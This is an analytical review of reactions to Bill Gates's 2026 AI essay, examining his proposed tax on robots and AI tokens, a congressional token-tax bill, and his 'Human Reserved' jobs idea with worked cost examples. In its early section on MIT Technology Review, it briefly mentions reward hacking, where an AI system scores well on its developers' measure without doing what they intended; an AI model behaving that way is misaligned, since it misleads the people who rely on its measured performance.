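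The Verge's *Bill Gates is deeply worried about AI* focuses more on his motives. It describes him as a former optimist who had been conspicuously quiet about AI and was now "seeking to reclaim a central role" in shaping it. Gates certainly intends to be involved, since he promises in the essay to raise AI with lawmakers whenever he is in Washington and with the leaders he meets abroad. It is hard to tell from outside whether he is motivated by ambition or concern, and it could easily be both. The Verge also calls him "deeply pessimistic", which fits his interviews better than the essay, because the essay spends so long on AI's benefits.

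MIT Technology Review interviewed Gates under the headline *Bill Gates says we've passed AI's danger thresholds. Now what?* The headline focuses on his complaint that the industry has ignored its own warning signs, and "Now what?" is the question he answers least fully in his essay. According to Forrest and Caravello, he told the magazine that AI may be difficult to steer reliably, and pointed to "reward hacking", in which a system learns to score well on the measure its developers set without doing what they wanted.

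In *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future* (2026), published by RealClearMarkets, Mark Mills doubts Gates's foresight more than his honesty, arguing that people who invent the future are generally bad at predicting it. If so, that is a reason to trust Gates's timetable less, but it doesn't make the opposite forecast more reliable, and many of the people making that forecast are inventors too.

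### The pushback that AFP predicted

On the day the essay came out, the news agency AFP predicted that Gates's stance would draw "significant pushback" from many in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration. In the story, which CTV News published, AFP said they blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation. The prediction was reasonable, because David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had warned in January that pessimism could make America lose its lead, as Tristan Bove (2026) reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*.

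However, AFP had been vague about the part of the essay most likely to provoke them. Gates said he would likely support a plan to slow AI down, but AFP reported that he would support a plan to ease the world into the AI era if one existed.

No named AI company, investor or administration official appears to have replied to the essay in public in August or September. Some may have replied privately, and the lack of public replies doesn't mean they agreed. Gates avoided criticising Microsoft or other companies by name, which may have made it easier for them to stay silent because they had no specific accusation to deny. He also had not gone to the administration first. When GeekWire asked whether he had taken his proposals to the White House, he replied that perhaps the reporter could tell him whom to talk to there. He told Axios that neither American party was very knowledgeable or thoughtful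 about AI.

In September President Trump called claims that AI could seriously harm people a "hoax", though there is no sign that he was answering Gates. Gates responded on 21 September. According to CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*, he said that Trump was where everybody else is at first, assuming that AI is like earlier technologies. The reply was gentle, considering that Trump had just dismissed Gates's main concern, and perhaps tactful, since Gates needs the American government for nearly everything he proposes.

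Trump's position remained far from Gates's. That week the president wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this view even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with technology executives including Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Meg Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, reported Trump's view that AI leaders "have to self-police". A month earlier, Gates had said "No, thanks!" to self-regulation for "the most dangerous tool ever invented" in comments to the New York Times.

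AFP was therefore right that the administration disagreed with Gates, but the disagreement didn't take the form of a reply to him.

In December, Gates's *My open letter to Congress about AI* proposed seven steps for the first 100 days of the session that begins in January 2027. They include vetting AI models before release and favouring the hiring of people, according to Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*. The August essay had not proposed such vetting. By asking one legislature to act by a deadline, the letter also comes closer to Etzioni's August recommendation that Congress act in its next session and not wait for institutions that would take years to build.

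## Was the tax meant as a brake, a correction or a source of money?

Gates meant the tax to be all three. It would slow automation a little, offset the tax code's bias towards machines and pay for retraining and a safety net, but he doesn't say which purpose matters most. Journalists and commentators tended to focus on one or two of these purposes.

The choice matters because each purpose calls for a different rate. A tax meant as a brake has to cost employers more than they save by automating. One meant as a correction only has to offset the advantage that the tax code now gives machines. A government that mainly wants money would set the rate that raises the most, and it would collect money only if employers kept automating.

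### Which purpose did people see?

Headlines tended to present the tax as a brake. Pringle's headline in Fortune was about deterring businesses from replacing people, although her article covers the other purposes too. She describes the tax treatment of robots as a loophole, and explains that governments will collect less income tax if fewer people work, just when they need more money for retraining and benefits. Axios reported that the tax would reduce companies' incentives to automate, which could describe either a brake or a correction.

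GeekWire described the tax as both a correction and a source of money, writing that it would change employers' incentives and help pay for retraining. The New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer described it as both a brake and a source of money. A few days later, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described the tax as a way to rebalance the tax system. Etzioni's *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* supports the robot tax for the same reason.

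The emphasis moved to raising money after Gates repeated the idea to Ezra Klein in late September. TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026) is mainly about replacing the revenue that governments lose when people stop earning wages.

Some opponents of AI taxes treat them only as a way to slow AI down. Bloomberg's editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), published four months before Gates's essay, described such taxes as an attempt to "hold back the tide". *Taxing AI compute would be a mistake*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that policymakers should leave the pace of AI alone and help workers change jobs, for example through training. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a brake, but one of Gates's reasons for the tax is to pay for such training.

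### How much does the tax code favour machines?

Gates contrasts the payroll tax on a worker with the immediate write-off for a robot. A company can deduct a worker's wages as well as the price of a robot, though a reader could easily conclude from this contrast that only the robot is deductible.

Suppose a profitable American company can either pay an employee $50,000 for a year's work or buy a $50,000 machine that does the same work and wears out after a year. The employer's payroll tax is 7.65% of wages (6.2% for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare), and the federal corporate tax rate is 21%.

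| | Employee | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wage or price | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $3,825 | $0 |
| Amount the company can deduct | $53,825 | $50,000 |
| Saving in corporate tax | $11,303 | $10,500 |
| Cost after tax | $42,522 | $39,500 |

The employee costs $3,022 more, and the payroll tax accounts for the whole difference. Each dollar the company spends lowers its corporate tax by 21 cents, whether the money goes to wages or the machine. The employee also pays 7.65% out of the $50,000, so the government collects $7,650 in payroll taxes on the job, plus income tax. It collects no similar taxes on the machine, though it taxes the wages and profits of whoever built it.

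The write-off can also matter when a machine lasts longer than a year, as most do. If a $250,000 machine replaces the same employee for five years, an immediate write-off cuts the company's tax by $52,500 in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over the five years would save the same total, but at $10,500 a year. At 5% interest, those five savings are worth about $47,700 at the start, so the immediate write-off gains the company about $4,800. Avoiding five years of payroll tax is worth about $13,700 on the same basis, nearly three times as much.

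Congress made the immediate write-off permanent in 2025. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) think the write-off creates a serious bias. They compare a company that pays $500,000 for a machine over ten years with one that pays an employee the same amount over the same ten years. The first company can deduct the full amount in year one, while the second has to deduct the wages as it pays them.

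Their example depends on how the company pays. If it borrows to buy the machine, it deducts money it hasn't yet spent, and it may be able to deduct the interest too. If it pays cash, it deducts the price when it pays, as it does with wages. This helps explain why tax experts can all favour neutrality and still disagree about the write-off. According to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the Tax Foundation cited neutrality when it opposed bills that would take the write-off away from data centres. Wamhoff and colleagues cite it to argue that companies should deduct a machine's cost gradually as it wears out.

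In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo looked at the tax system more broadly, including the taxes that workers and investors pay themselves. They estimated an effective tax rate of at least 25% on labour, and of about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax law. They concluded that American companies automate more than is efficient. They preferred to tax labour less and capital more, with a tax on automation as a second-best option.

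So Gates is right that the tax code favours machines, though the write-off is probably the smaller part of the problem. But removing the bias wouldn't save many of the jobs he worries about. In his example, a worker is paid $20 an hour and a robot costs $10. The employer's payroll tax adds $1.53 an hour to the cost of the worker. If the government charged the same tax on the robot, the worker would cost $21.53 an hour and the robot $11.53, so the employer would still buy the robot.

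Congress could also remove the bias by cutting taxes on labor. In March, Angelo (2026) reported in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’* that Yang had proposed taxing AI instead. In the one-year example, abolishing the employer's payroll tax would close the gap without making the machine more expensive. But the government would lose $3,825 for each such worker and would immediately need another source of money.

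### A tax that stops automation raises little

Three weeks before the essay, Gordon and Patel wrote in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that slowing AI and raising revenue "pull in opposite directions". A tax that greatly reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does so because companies keep using AI.

Suppose ten employers could each replace one worker with AI. One would save $1,000 a year, another $2,000, and so on up to $10,000. A tax of $2,500 a year for each replaced worker would deter two employers and collect $20,000 from the other eight. A tax of $5,500 would deter five and collect $27,500. At $9,500, the tax would protect nine of the ten jobs but collect only $9,500.

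When the tax is low, raising it can both slow automation further and bring in more money. An increase from $2,500 to $5,500 does both, saving three more jobs. The two purposes start to conflict when the rate is high enough to stop most automation. Gates wants to slow automation only "a little", so he seems to have a low rate in mind. His purposes are compatible at a low rate, but most of the automation he fears would go ahead.

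Lower revenue isn't necessarily a failure either, because the nine workers who keep their jobs in the example still pay tax on their wages and don't need retraining. It becomes a problem if a government has promised to fund something permanent from the tax, such as a larger safety net, because the government would then need automation to continue.

Gates thinks governments will need the money because they depend so heavily on taxing work. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts labour's share of US federal tax revenue at about three quarters. However, a government that loses payroll tax may collect more from company profits. Gordon and Patel describe research by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, who modelled several ways AI might affect the federal budget. In every scenario, AI reduced the debt projected in thirty years' time by 39 to 49 percentage points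 of GDP. The reduction was greatest when workers lost their jobs to AI and the gains went to the wealthy.

This is evidence against the idea that mass automation must bankrupt the government, but federal debt would still rise from 101% of GDP to about 126% in the best case, and the displaced workers would still need help. Gordon and Patel conclude that Congress should tax income from capital more effectively, since most of AI's gains are likely to go there. They doubt that a special tax on AI could raise enough.

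Gates moved partly in their direction in November. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option*, reported that Gates told the Financial Times that tax systems would have to change in a world of AI, "including the ability to tax people with huge wealth". A tax on billionaires would raise money without discouraging any particular employer from automating, but it would not correct the choice between a worker and a machine.

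### The efficiency objection

Economists' usual objection is that taxing machines makes an economy less productive. Some companies will stick with a costlier method to avoid a tax on the machines or AI they use, whereas a tax on what consumers buy still leaves companies every reason to produce it as cheaply as possible.

The tax can also accumulate along a chain of suppliers. A software firm that pays tax on its tokens will charge a parts manufacturer more. The manufacturer pays tax on its own tokens and charges a carmaker more. The carmaker does the same to its customers, so the price of the car includes tax paid by all three companies.

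For these reasons, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when consumers buy them and exempt sales between businesses. They accept a token tax on consumer chatbots, but not on AI that companies use in manufacturing or research. They also oppose taxing the ownership or operation of robots for now, though they think governments might need to tax AI systems directly if those systems ever ran companies by themselves. Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, and the company had no say in the analysis.

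The paper's tax would raise money efficiently but be a poor brake on automation. A student learning algebra from a chatbot would pay it, while a manufacturer that replaced its planners with AI would not, which is roughly the reverse of what Gates wants.

The objection is as old as Gates's proposal. Pringle recalls that in 2017 the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called the robot tax "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, said at the time that it would discourage investment and lower growth. He added that some robots make workers more productive, so taxing those robots could reduce hiring and wage growth. He said he was judging by the data then available, which predated the current AI boom.

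Gates replies that his critics overlook the broader value of work to individuals and society. That is reasonable, because measures of economic output don't include what a job means to the person who has it, or what happens to a town when many people lose theirs. But Gates doesn't estimate how much the tax would reduce output or how many jobs it would save, so it is hard to tell whether the inefficiency would be as small as he suggests. A government could also encourage employment without discouraging useful machines by subsidising low wages, although it would have to fund the subsidy.

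Gates may also concede too much by accepting that the tax is inefficient. If the tax code already favours machines, a tax that only cancels that advantage should make the economy more efficient, because companies would compare people and machines by what they really cost. He needs to defend inefficiency only if the tax goes further than that or also falls on AI that replaces nobody.

One industry leader, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did answer Gates publicly on this proposal. He told Fox Business that he saw "something very, very different" (Pringle, 2026, *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*). He expects AI to disrupt many jobs but to create more than it destroys. He argues that companies want to grow, so when they become more productive they hire more people.

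If Huang is right, there will be less need for a brake and fewer displaced workers to support. But his argument relies on past experience, and Gates's central claim is that AI is different because it can also do much of the new work that growing companies create. Huang also has an interest in the answer, since Nvidia's chips process the tokens Gates would tax. He has said, however, that he is "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the ultra-wealthy more.

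### Robots, tokens and the uses Gates wants to spare

A government has to define robots before it can tax them. A humanoid machine that carries bricks would surely count. Dishwashers, cash machines and self-checkout tills also do work that people used to do for pay, but few people would want a new tax on dishwashers.

Congress could try to tax the loss of jobs instead of the machine. Wamhoff and colleagues think this would be fairly straightforward when a warehouse installs robots and dismisses hundreds of people, but much harder when a law firm starts using AI and hires fewer paralegals. Tax officials would also have to separate jobs lost to automation from those lost to a recession, a merger or outsourcing. A new company that used machines from the start would have no lost jobs to tax, and Gates expects such companies to automate if established ones hold back.

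Tokens are easier to count, but they aren't a standard unit. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different token counts in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. AI companies decide how to divide data into tokens and can change their method, so a fixed charge per token would reward a company for making each token bigger.

A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids that problem, but the amount it raises per token falls as fast as prices do. At the prices Etzioni cites, a 2% tax on a million tokens would have raised 40 cents in late 2022 and about a seventh of a cent two years later, for the same level of performance. Revenue would hold up only if people used far more tokens or paid for better models. A fixed charge of 40 cents per million tokens would have raised the same amount throughout, but by late 2024 it would have been nearly six times the price of the tokens.

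Gates wants to spare beneficial uses of AI, and the simplest way to do that is probably to exempt certain customers, such as schools and hospitals. But a hospital might use the same model to read scans and to replace its billing clerks.

### Greg Casar's token tax

Congress already had a token tax bill when Gates published the essay. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. *The AI Token Tax*, a New York Times interview with Casar, connected the bill to Gates's proposal.

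The bill would tax companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, each company would pay the larger of two amounts every year, either 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of what it earns from AI services, including certain deals with related companies. Casar told the New York Times that using two measures would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

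The token calculation gives the larger amount only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's taxable sales. That could happen if the company gave away a lot of AI use for free. For a company that sells most of its tokens at the market price, Casar's token tax would amount to a 3% tax on sales.

Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less on U-4, a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work. Both rates rise when unemployment is higher. The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses and has a special rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company using such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. It would be just as difficult to enforce that rule, because someone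 would have to prove why a job disappeared.

All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including childcare, health, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and paid family leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training each year.

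Gates puts more emphasis on retraining, while Casar compared relying on it alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". Casar also prefers paid work to a small universal basic income. If Gates is right that there will be far fewer jobs, creating jobs is a more direct answer than training people for ones that may not exist.

Casar's office says the bill would help offset the tax break for automating a job, but at the starting rates it would offset very little. Suppose an employer spends $10,000 a year on AI instead of paying an employee $50,000, and the AI company passes on the whole 3% tax. The employer pays an extra $300 but avoids $3,825 in payroll tax. The tax is therefore mainly a source of money, at least until unemployment rises.

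Linking the rate to unemployment makes the tax work partly like insurance, since it would grow as more people needed help. It would also rise in an ordinary recession unrelated to AI. Common Dreams reported in May that Casar preferred this approach to a higher corporate tax because employers might dismiss workers before AI companies made any profit to tax.

Some people in the industry have accepted the principle. Osmonbekov reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, even though it was against his economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use. OpenAI has proposed taxes connected to automated labour, according to The News International. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when Fortune asked whether they supported the AI taxes before Congress.

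The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), has made little progress. It was referred to two House committees, Education and Workforce, and Ways and Means. Ro Khanna of California joined as a sponsor on 20 August, and PRIA lists no roll-call votes. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it.

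### From taxing robots to taxing labour

Gates first proposed the tax in February 2017, in an interview with the business news site Quartz that the World Economic Forum (2017) republished. He said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income and Social Security tax on it, and that if a robot did the same work, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". Morris (2017) reported in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* that either the robot's owner or its maker could pay, and that the money would help retrain factory workers, drivers and cashiers for jobs in fields such as health and education.

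The European Parliament had just considered a similar tax, but left it out of the new robotics rules it voted for on 16 February, by 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. Quartz published the interview a day later, so the vote wasn't a response to Gates, although Stan (2026), in *How Bill Gates uses AI*, writes that Europe "answered that question the same month". The resolution had no legal force by itself, because only the European Commission could propose the law the Parliament wanted.

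Gates was more exact in his interview with Klein, which aired on 29 September 2026. The News International quotes him as suggesting that governments define a "unit of labour" and charge the same FICA tax (the US payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare) "independent of whether that's delivered by a human or robot". This is the clearest statement of the tax as a correction and, unlike the essay, it includes a rate. That rate is lower than he implied in 2017, when he wanted a robot's taxes to reflect a worker's income tax as well.

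Such a tax would avoid the problem of counting tokens. Suppose a call centre pays an employee $200 a day to answer 50 calls, or $4 a call. The employer's payroll tax is about 31 cents a call, and the employee pays the same amount. The tax on a call answered by AI could be 31 cents, or 61 cents if the government wanted both halves, however many tokens the call used.

The units would be hard to define. A call is easy to count, but a lawyer's advice or a manager's decision is not. A government could charge by the hour, but a machine might do a day's work in a minute. Once AI answers nearly all calls, there may be no human wage left to base the tax on.

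The new version also makes it harder to protect the uses Gates considers beneficial. An AI tutor makes education cheaper largely by doing work that a school would otherwise pay a person to do. If the government taxes a unit of labour equally whether a person or a machine performs it, the tax applies to the tutor too, unless lawmakers exempt the kinds of replacement they consider beneficial.

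## What did people take "Human Reserved" to mean?

Most outlets took "Human Reserved" to mean a ban on replacing people with AI or robots in certain jobs. Some described it as temporary protection for workers who can't easily change careers, or as a requirement that a person stay in charge of work that AI helps with. Gates wants each of these for different kinds of work, so most reports were right about part of his idea. The biggest mistake, made by a few outlets, was reporting that he wanted to reserve 40% of jobs. That was the most he could imagine reserving, but he didn't propose it.

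### Ban, shelter or human control

According to TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* (2026), Gates argues that AI "should not be allowed to replace people in certain jobs". The commentator Alex Goryachev wrote of jobs "walled off from AI and automation".

Gates's essay is less definite. Tom's Guide's *‘Human Reserved’* quotes him as writing "we should designate some jobs as Human Reserved". But in the passage that explains the idea, which ESTE (2026) translated in full, he mostly predicts that people will set some activities aside, and says countries should consider reserving some jobs now. He doesn't mention a law there, though he does ask how to stop companies from getting around the rules, so he must expect somebody to make them. A legal ban is a reasonable guess at what he has in mind, at least for some jobs.

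The headline of Allwork.Space's *Bill Gates Proposes ‘Human-Reserved’ Jobs AI Should Never Do* overstates how long some of the bans would last. Gates told Axios that people would do only some of the jobs "forever". "Never" fits work such as a doctor breaking bad news. Protection would be temporary for workers such as those in manufacturing who are later in their careers, and machines might take over a factory job in fifteen years.

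ThePrint's *Bill Gates wants job reservation for humans in the AI era* (2026) covers both permanent and temporary protection, and adds that Gates doesn't want to freeze every vulnerable occupation in place. But its headline may have suggested a fixed share of jobs to Indian readers, because "reservation" in India usually refers to quotas of government jobs and university places for disadvantaged groups.

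Decrypt, a technology news site, ran a headline that made Human Reserved sound like a guarantee against dismissal, but it would be much weaker than that. If only people may work as carers, a nursing home can still dismiss a carer and hire another, or close. Even the temporary protection Gates describes would only stop an employer from giving a builder's work to a machine, and wouldn't help the builder if people stopped buying houses.

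Tom's Guide best explains the third possibility, that reserving work for people needn't mean banning AI from it. A teacher might use AI to see where a student is struggling, and a doctor might use it to analyse medical information while remaining responsible for the patient. Gates similarly told Axios that in education and health care "you wouldn't want to completely ban" AI. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens* (2026) also describes the idea as deciding which functions inside a hospital stay with people.

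Keeping a person in charge may not save many jobs. Suppose a school has 500 pupils and 20 teachers, each with a class of 25. If AI lets a teacher manage 50 pupils, the school needs only ten teachers, even though every class still has a human in charge. Gates hopes AI will free teachers to spend more time with individual students, but that would happen only if the school kept most of its teachers.

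The Next Web also writes that Gates's mechanism is "tax rather than prohibition". This confuses two of his proposals, because a job isn't reserved if an employer can pay a tax and automate it anyway.

### Which of Gates's examples would last?

Gates gives a reason for most of his examples but rarely says how long protection should last, so the last column of this table is partly inferred from his reasons.

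| Example | Where he gave it | Reason for keeping people | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care of a parent with Alzheimer's | Essay | The care was "irreplaceably human" | Permanent |
| News of an incurable disease | Essay | A robot could deliver it but shouldn't | Permanent |
| A 55-year-old construction worker | Essay | The worker can't easily change jobs | Until retirement |
| Teaching | Essay and Axios | None stated, but a person should be in charge | Unclear |
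| Childcare | Axios | People are better suited to it | Probably permanent |
| Jury service | Axios | People are better suited to it | Probably permanent |
| Elder care in Japan | Essay | None, since Japan may welcome robots | No protection |

The construction worker is the only person in the table whom Gates wants to protect for the worker's own sake. The permanent examples mostly benefit somebody else, such as the patient, the child or the defendant. A government could agree with Gates about protecting the patient and still leave the construction worker to find another job.

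Temporary protection could also mean several things. Suppose a building firm employs 100 bricklayers, spread evenly in age from 25 to 64. The government could forbid bricklaying robots for ten years, which would protect everyone but encourage 25-year-olds to enter a trade that might soon disappear. It could instead protect only the 25 bricklayers who are 55 or older, the last of whom would reach 65 after ten years, and let the firm replace the other 75 immediately. Or it could let the firm add a robot only when a bricklayer retires, in which case full automation would take 40 years. Gates's suggestion of "phasing in AI slowly over years or decades" could include any of these.

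Jury service is an odd example because it isn't a job. Jurors serve only briefly, and reserving the work for people would save almost no employment. US federal law already requires jurors to be adult citizens, so in that sense it is Human Reserved now. The example makes more sense if Gates is thinking about activities as well as occupations. In the essay he writes of "certain things for only people to do". HRD's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work* quotes that phrase but describes the idea as protecting occupations.

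His reason for choosing childcare and jury service is also weaker than his reason for keeping robots from delivering a diagnosis. If people are clearly better at childcare, many parents will choose them without a rule reserving the work for humans. Such a rule matters when a machine is as good as a person, or nearly as good and much cheaper.

Gates says that no robot "could or should" have cared for his father, yet he accepts that Japan might welcome robot carers. These views are hard to reconcile, but the most likely explanation is that some Japanese families may have to choose between a robot carer and no carer. The Star's *AI is coming for our ageing parents, ready or not* (2026), a commentary published four months before the essay, cites an expected shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. But it says that Japan's long effort to develop eldercare robots has had mixed results, and warns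 that governments may use the technology to avoid harder solutions, such as paying carers more.

If a shortage of carers justifies robots in Japan, it may justify them elsewhere too. Etzioni rejected reserving care work for humans partly because the United States doesn't have enough carers either. Gates could still say that families who can find a human carer should have one, but that would be a preference for people rather than a rule against robots.

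None of Gates's examples is an office job, although he expects some office work to be among the first affected. He presents them only as examples, so he may intend to protect some office work too, but he doesn't say which. Protecting a 55-year-old's existing job doesn't help a 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a paralegal. It could make things worse if an employer that can't replace its older staff saves money by hiring fewer young people.

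### Where did the 40% come from?

Gates told Axios in an interview that he had been trying to calculate how much employment could plausibly survive by being reserved for humans. "In a very extreme form of it", he could imagine initially reserving 40% of jobs, "but that's as high as I can get." He said even 40% was harder to reach than he had expected. The figure doesn't appear in the essay's passage on Human Reserved.

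This makes 40% a ceiling. Axios's word "initially" also matters, because the share would fall as temporary protections ended.

In GeekWire's slightly different account, 40% sounds more like a target. It reported that Gates had discussed the idea with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and considered ways to raise the share of work reserved for people to 40%, including shorter workdays and earlier retirement, which would spread the remaining work among more people. Perhaps Gates set himself the target as an exercise and found that he could reach it only by making drastic assumptions. Neither article says whether he or Claude first suggested the number, and neither describes a calculation that others could check.

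Shorter workdays can greatly increase the percentage of workers in reserved jobs. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total, and the government reserves 1,200 of those hours for people, enough for 30 full-time jobs. If everyone worked 30 hours a week, the same 1,200 hours would employ 40 people. Earlier retirement could have a similar effect. If 25 of the 100 people retired, the 30 full-time jobs would employ 40% of the remaining 75.

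In both cases the government has reserved only 30% of the original work. People working 30 hours would also earn a quarter less unless their hourly pay rose, and the new retirees would need an income. So reserving "40% of jobs" might leave people with far less than 40% of today's work.

Some outlets reported the 40% ceiling as a demand. The Business Index's *Bill Gates Wants 40% Of Jobs Off Limits To AI* (2026) came out the day after the Axios interview. Its summary says the essay proposes to "shield 40% of roles from AI". AskFuzz, a news-summary site, describes a "comprehensive proposal" to reserve approximately 40% of jobs. It also attributes the examples of childcare and jury service to the essay, though Gates gave them to Axios.

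The Next Web correctly calls 40% a ceiling, but says it is the most Gates thinks society could "realistically" reserve. Gates had called that figure "very extreme", which is nearly the opposite. Readers of The Next Web might expect something close to 40%, while Axios readers would expect much less.

The Business Index is also wrong to call 40% of jobs "safe" and to compare the plan to a lifeboat missing 60% of its seats. Gates didn't say that AI would eliminate every job outside the reserve. Some would survive because machines did them badly or cost too much, and he expects cheaper software to create new demand for some engineers. Reserved jobs wouldn't be completely safe either, since employers could still close or cut staff.

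### Who would decide, and how?

Redmond Channel Partner (2026), a technology trade publication, said Human Reserved might matter more than another call for AI regulation. If so, much depends on questions Gates leaves open: who decides what to reserve and by what criteria, how to stop companies from cheating, and what happens to trade.

Several outlets assumed that governments would decide which jobs to reserve. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Human reserved’* (2026), for example, summarised the idea as a call for government to keep some jobs off-limits to automation. Gates wants elected officials to take part in a public process alongside educators, health workers and community leaders. He thinks religious leaders can also help, because they spend their lives thinking about what it means to be human. He doesn't say who would settle disagreements among these groups.

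Tom's Guide mentions parents as another group who might decide. It says they may still want people to look after their children, even if machines could do it safely. Leaving the choice to parents would avoid a national argument over childcare, but it wouldn't reserve the work for people. Families that needed to save money might choose machines, and human care could become something only richer families buy. A ban would stop families from choosing machines, but it wouldn't make human care any cheaper.

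To decide what to reserve for humans, Tom's Guide suggests asking both whether AI can do something and whether we want it to. That is a good summary of Gates's thinking, but people will want different things. A patient might rather hear bad news immediately from a machine than wait three days for a doctor. Some people might find it easier to tell a machine about an embarrassing problem.

AInauten's *Bill Gates calls for ‘human reserved’ jobs in face of AI takeover* approves of the idea of protected zones in care, education and justice because governments could act on it. It says the difficulty is drawing the boundary, since almost no job consists entirely of tasks that AI can't do. A carer, for example, talks to a patient, lifts the patient out of bed, orders medicine and fills in forms. Few people would object to AI filling in the forms. A law that reserved the whole occupation might keep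 carers busy with paperwork, but if it reserved only the conversation, an employer might use a robot for the lifting and hire fewer carers.

The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *The turbulent AI era is here*, rejects the economic criterion. He argues that people want "a secure and meaningful life" rather than jobs in themselves, and that a job is currently most people's only route to one. If he is right, protecting the construction worker's job is worthwhile only until society can offer something better. His objection doesn't affect the case of the incurable disease, where Gates is worried about the patient, not the doctor's job.

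Affordability is another possible criterion. In October, *‘Humans Only’* by Sunny K S described India's challenge as protecting livelihoods while keeping essential services affordable. These aims can conflict even when everyone agrees that human care is better. A village without a doctor may gain more from an AI diagnosis than from a rule that only doctors may diagnose.

### How could companies get around the rules?

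Axios and The Next Web both repeat Gates's question about evasion, but neither answers it. How easily people could evade the rule would depend on what it required.

A complete ban would be easiest to enforce on work an inspector can watch, such as laying bricks or feeding residents in a nursing home. It would be harder to enforce on legal memos, because one written by an AI model might look the same as one written by a person. The inspector would need access to the law firm's computer records, and the firm could send the work to a contractor abroad.

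A rule requiring a human in charge would be easier to evade than a ban. A company could employ one therapist to "supervise" a chatbot that was talking to 1,000 patients at once. The therapist might approve its advice without reading it, and the company could still truthfully say that a person was responsible. A government could respond by limiting the number of patients per therapist, as many governments already limit the number of small children per childcare worker. A low limit would protect more jobs and give patients more attention, but if there weren't enough therapists, some patients would get no therapy.

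Evasion also becomes more tempting as machines get cheaper. A builder who saves $1 an hour by using an illegal robot has little reason to risk a fine, but one who saves $15 an hour may accept the risk.

### What would happen to trade?

Suppose one country reserves furniture-making for people and another lets robots do it. Each chair takes five hours to make and needs $40 of wood. The worker costs $20 an hour and the robot $10, as in Gates's comparison, and shipping a chair between the countries costs $10.

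| | Made by people at home | Made by robots abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | $40 | $40 |
| Five hours of work | $100 | $50 |
| Shipping | $0 | $10 |
| Total cost | $140 | $100 |

If the first country allows free trade, most shoppers will buy the imported chair. The country's furniture workers will lose their jobs to robots abroad, even though local factories use none, so the reservation will have failed.

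The country could put a $40 tariff on each imported chair. Both chairs would then cost $140, and the local factory could survive. Shoppers would pay for the protection, and the foreign government might respond with tariffs of its own. A tariff on every foreign chair would also penalize countries that still employed people to make them. Limiting the tariff to robot-made chairs would require inspections of foreign factories, because customs officers would have trouble telling how a chair was made. A manufacturer might also avoid that tariff by having robots do nearly all the work and paying a person to attach the legs.

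The government could also subsidise the local factory by $40 a chair, so that shoppers could buy one for $100. If the factory made 100,000 chairs a year, the subsidy would cost taxpayers $4 million. Making the chairs would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 full-time jobs, so each job would cost taxpayers $16,000 a year.

Either policy would become more expensive as robots improved. If the robot's cost fell to $5 an hour, the imported chair would cost $75, and the tariff or subsidy would have to rise from $40 to $65. A tariff also wouldn't help the local factory sell abroad. With shipping, its chair would cost $150 in the other country, compared with $90 for the robot-made one.

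The two countries could avoid this by agreeing to reserve the same work, but the country with robots would give up a profitable export and have to trust the other not to cheat. A temporary reservation would be easier to afford, because the government could reduce the tariff or subsidy as older workers retired, unless the industry persuaded it not to.

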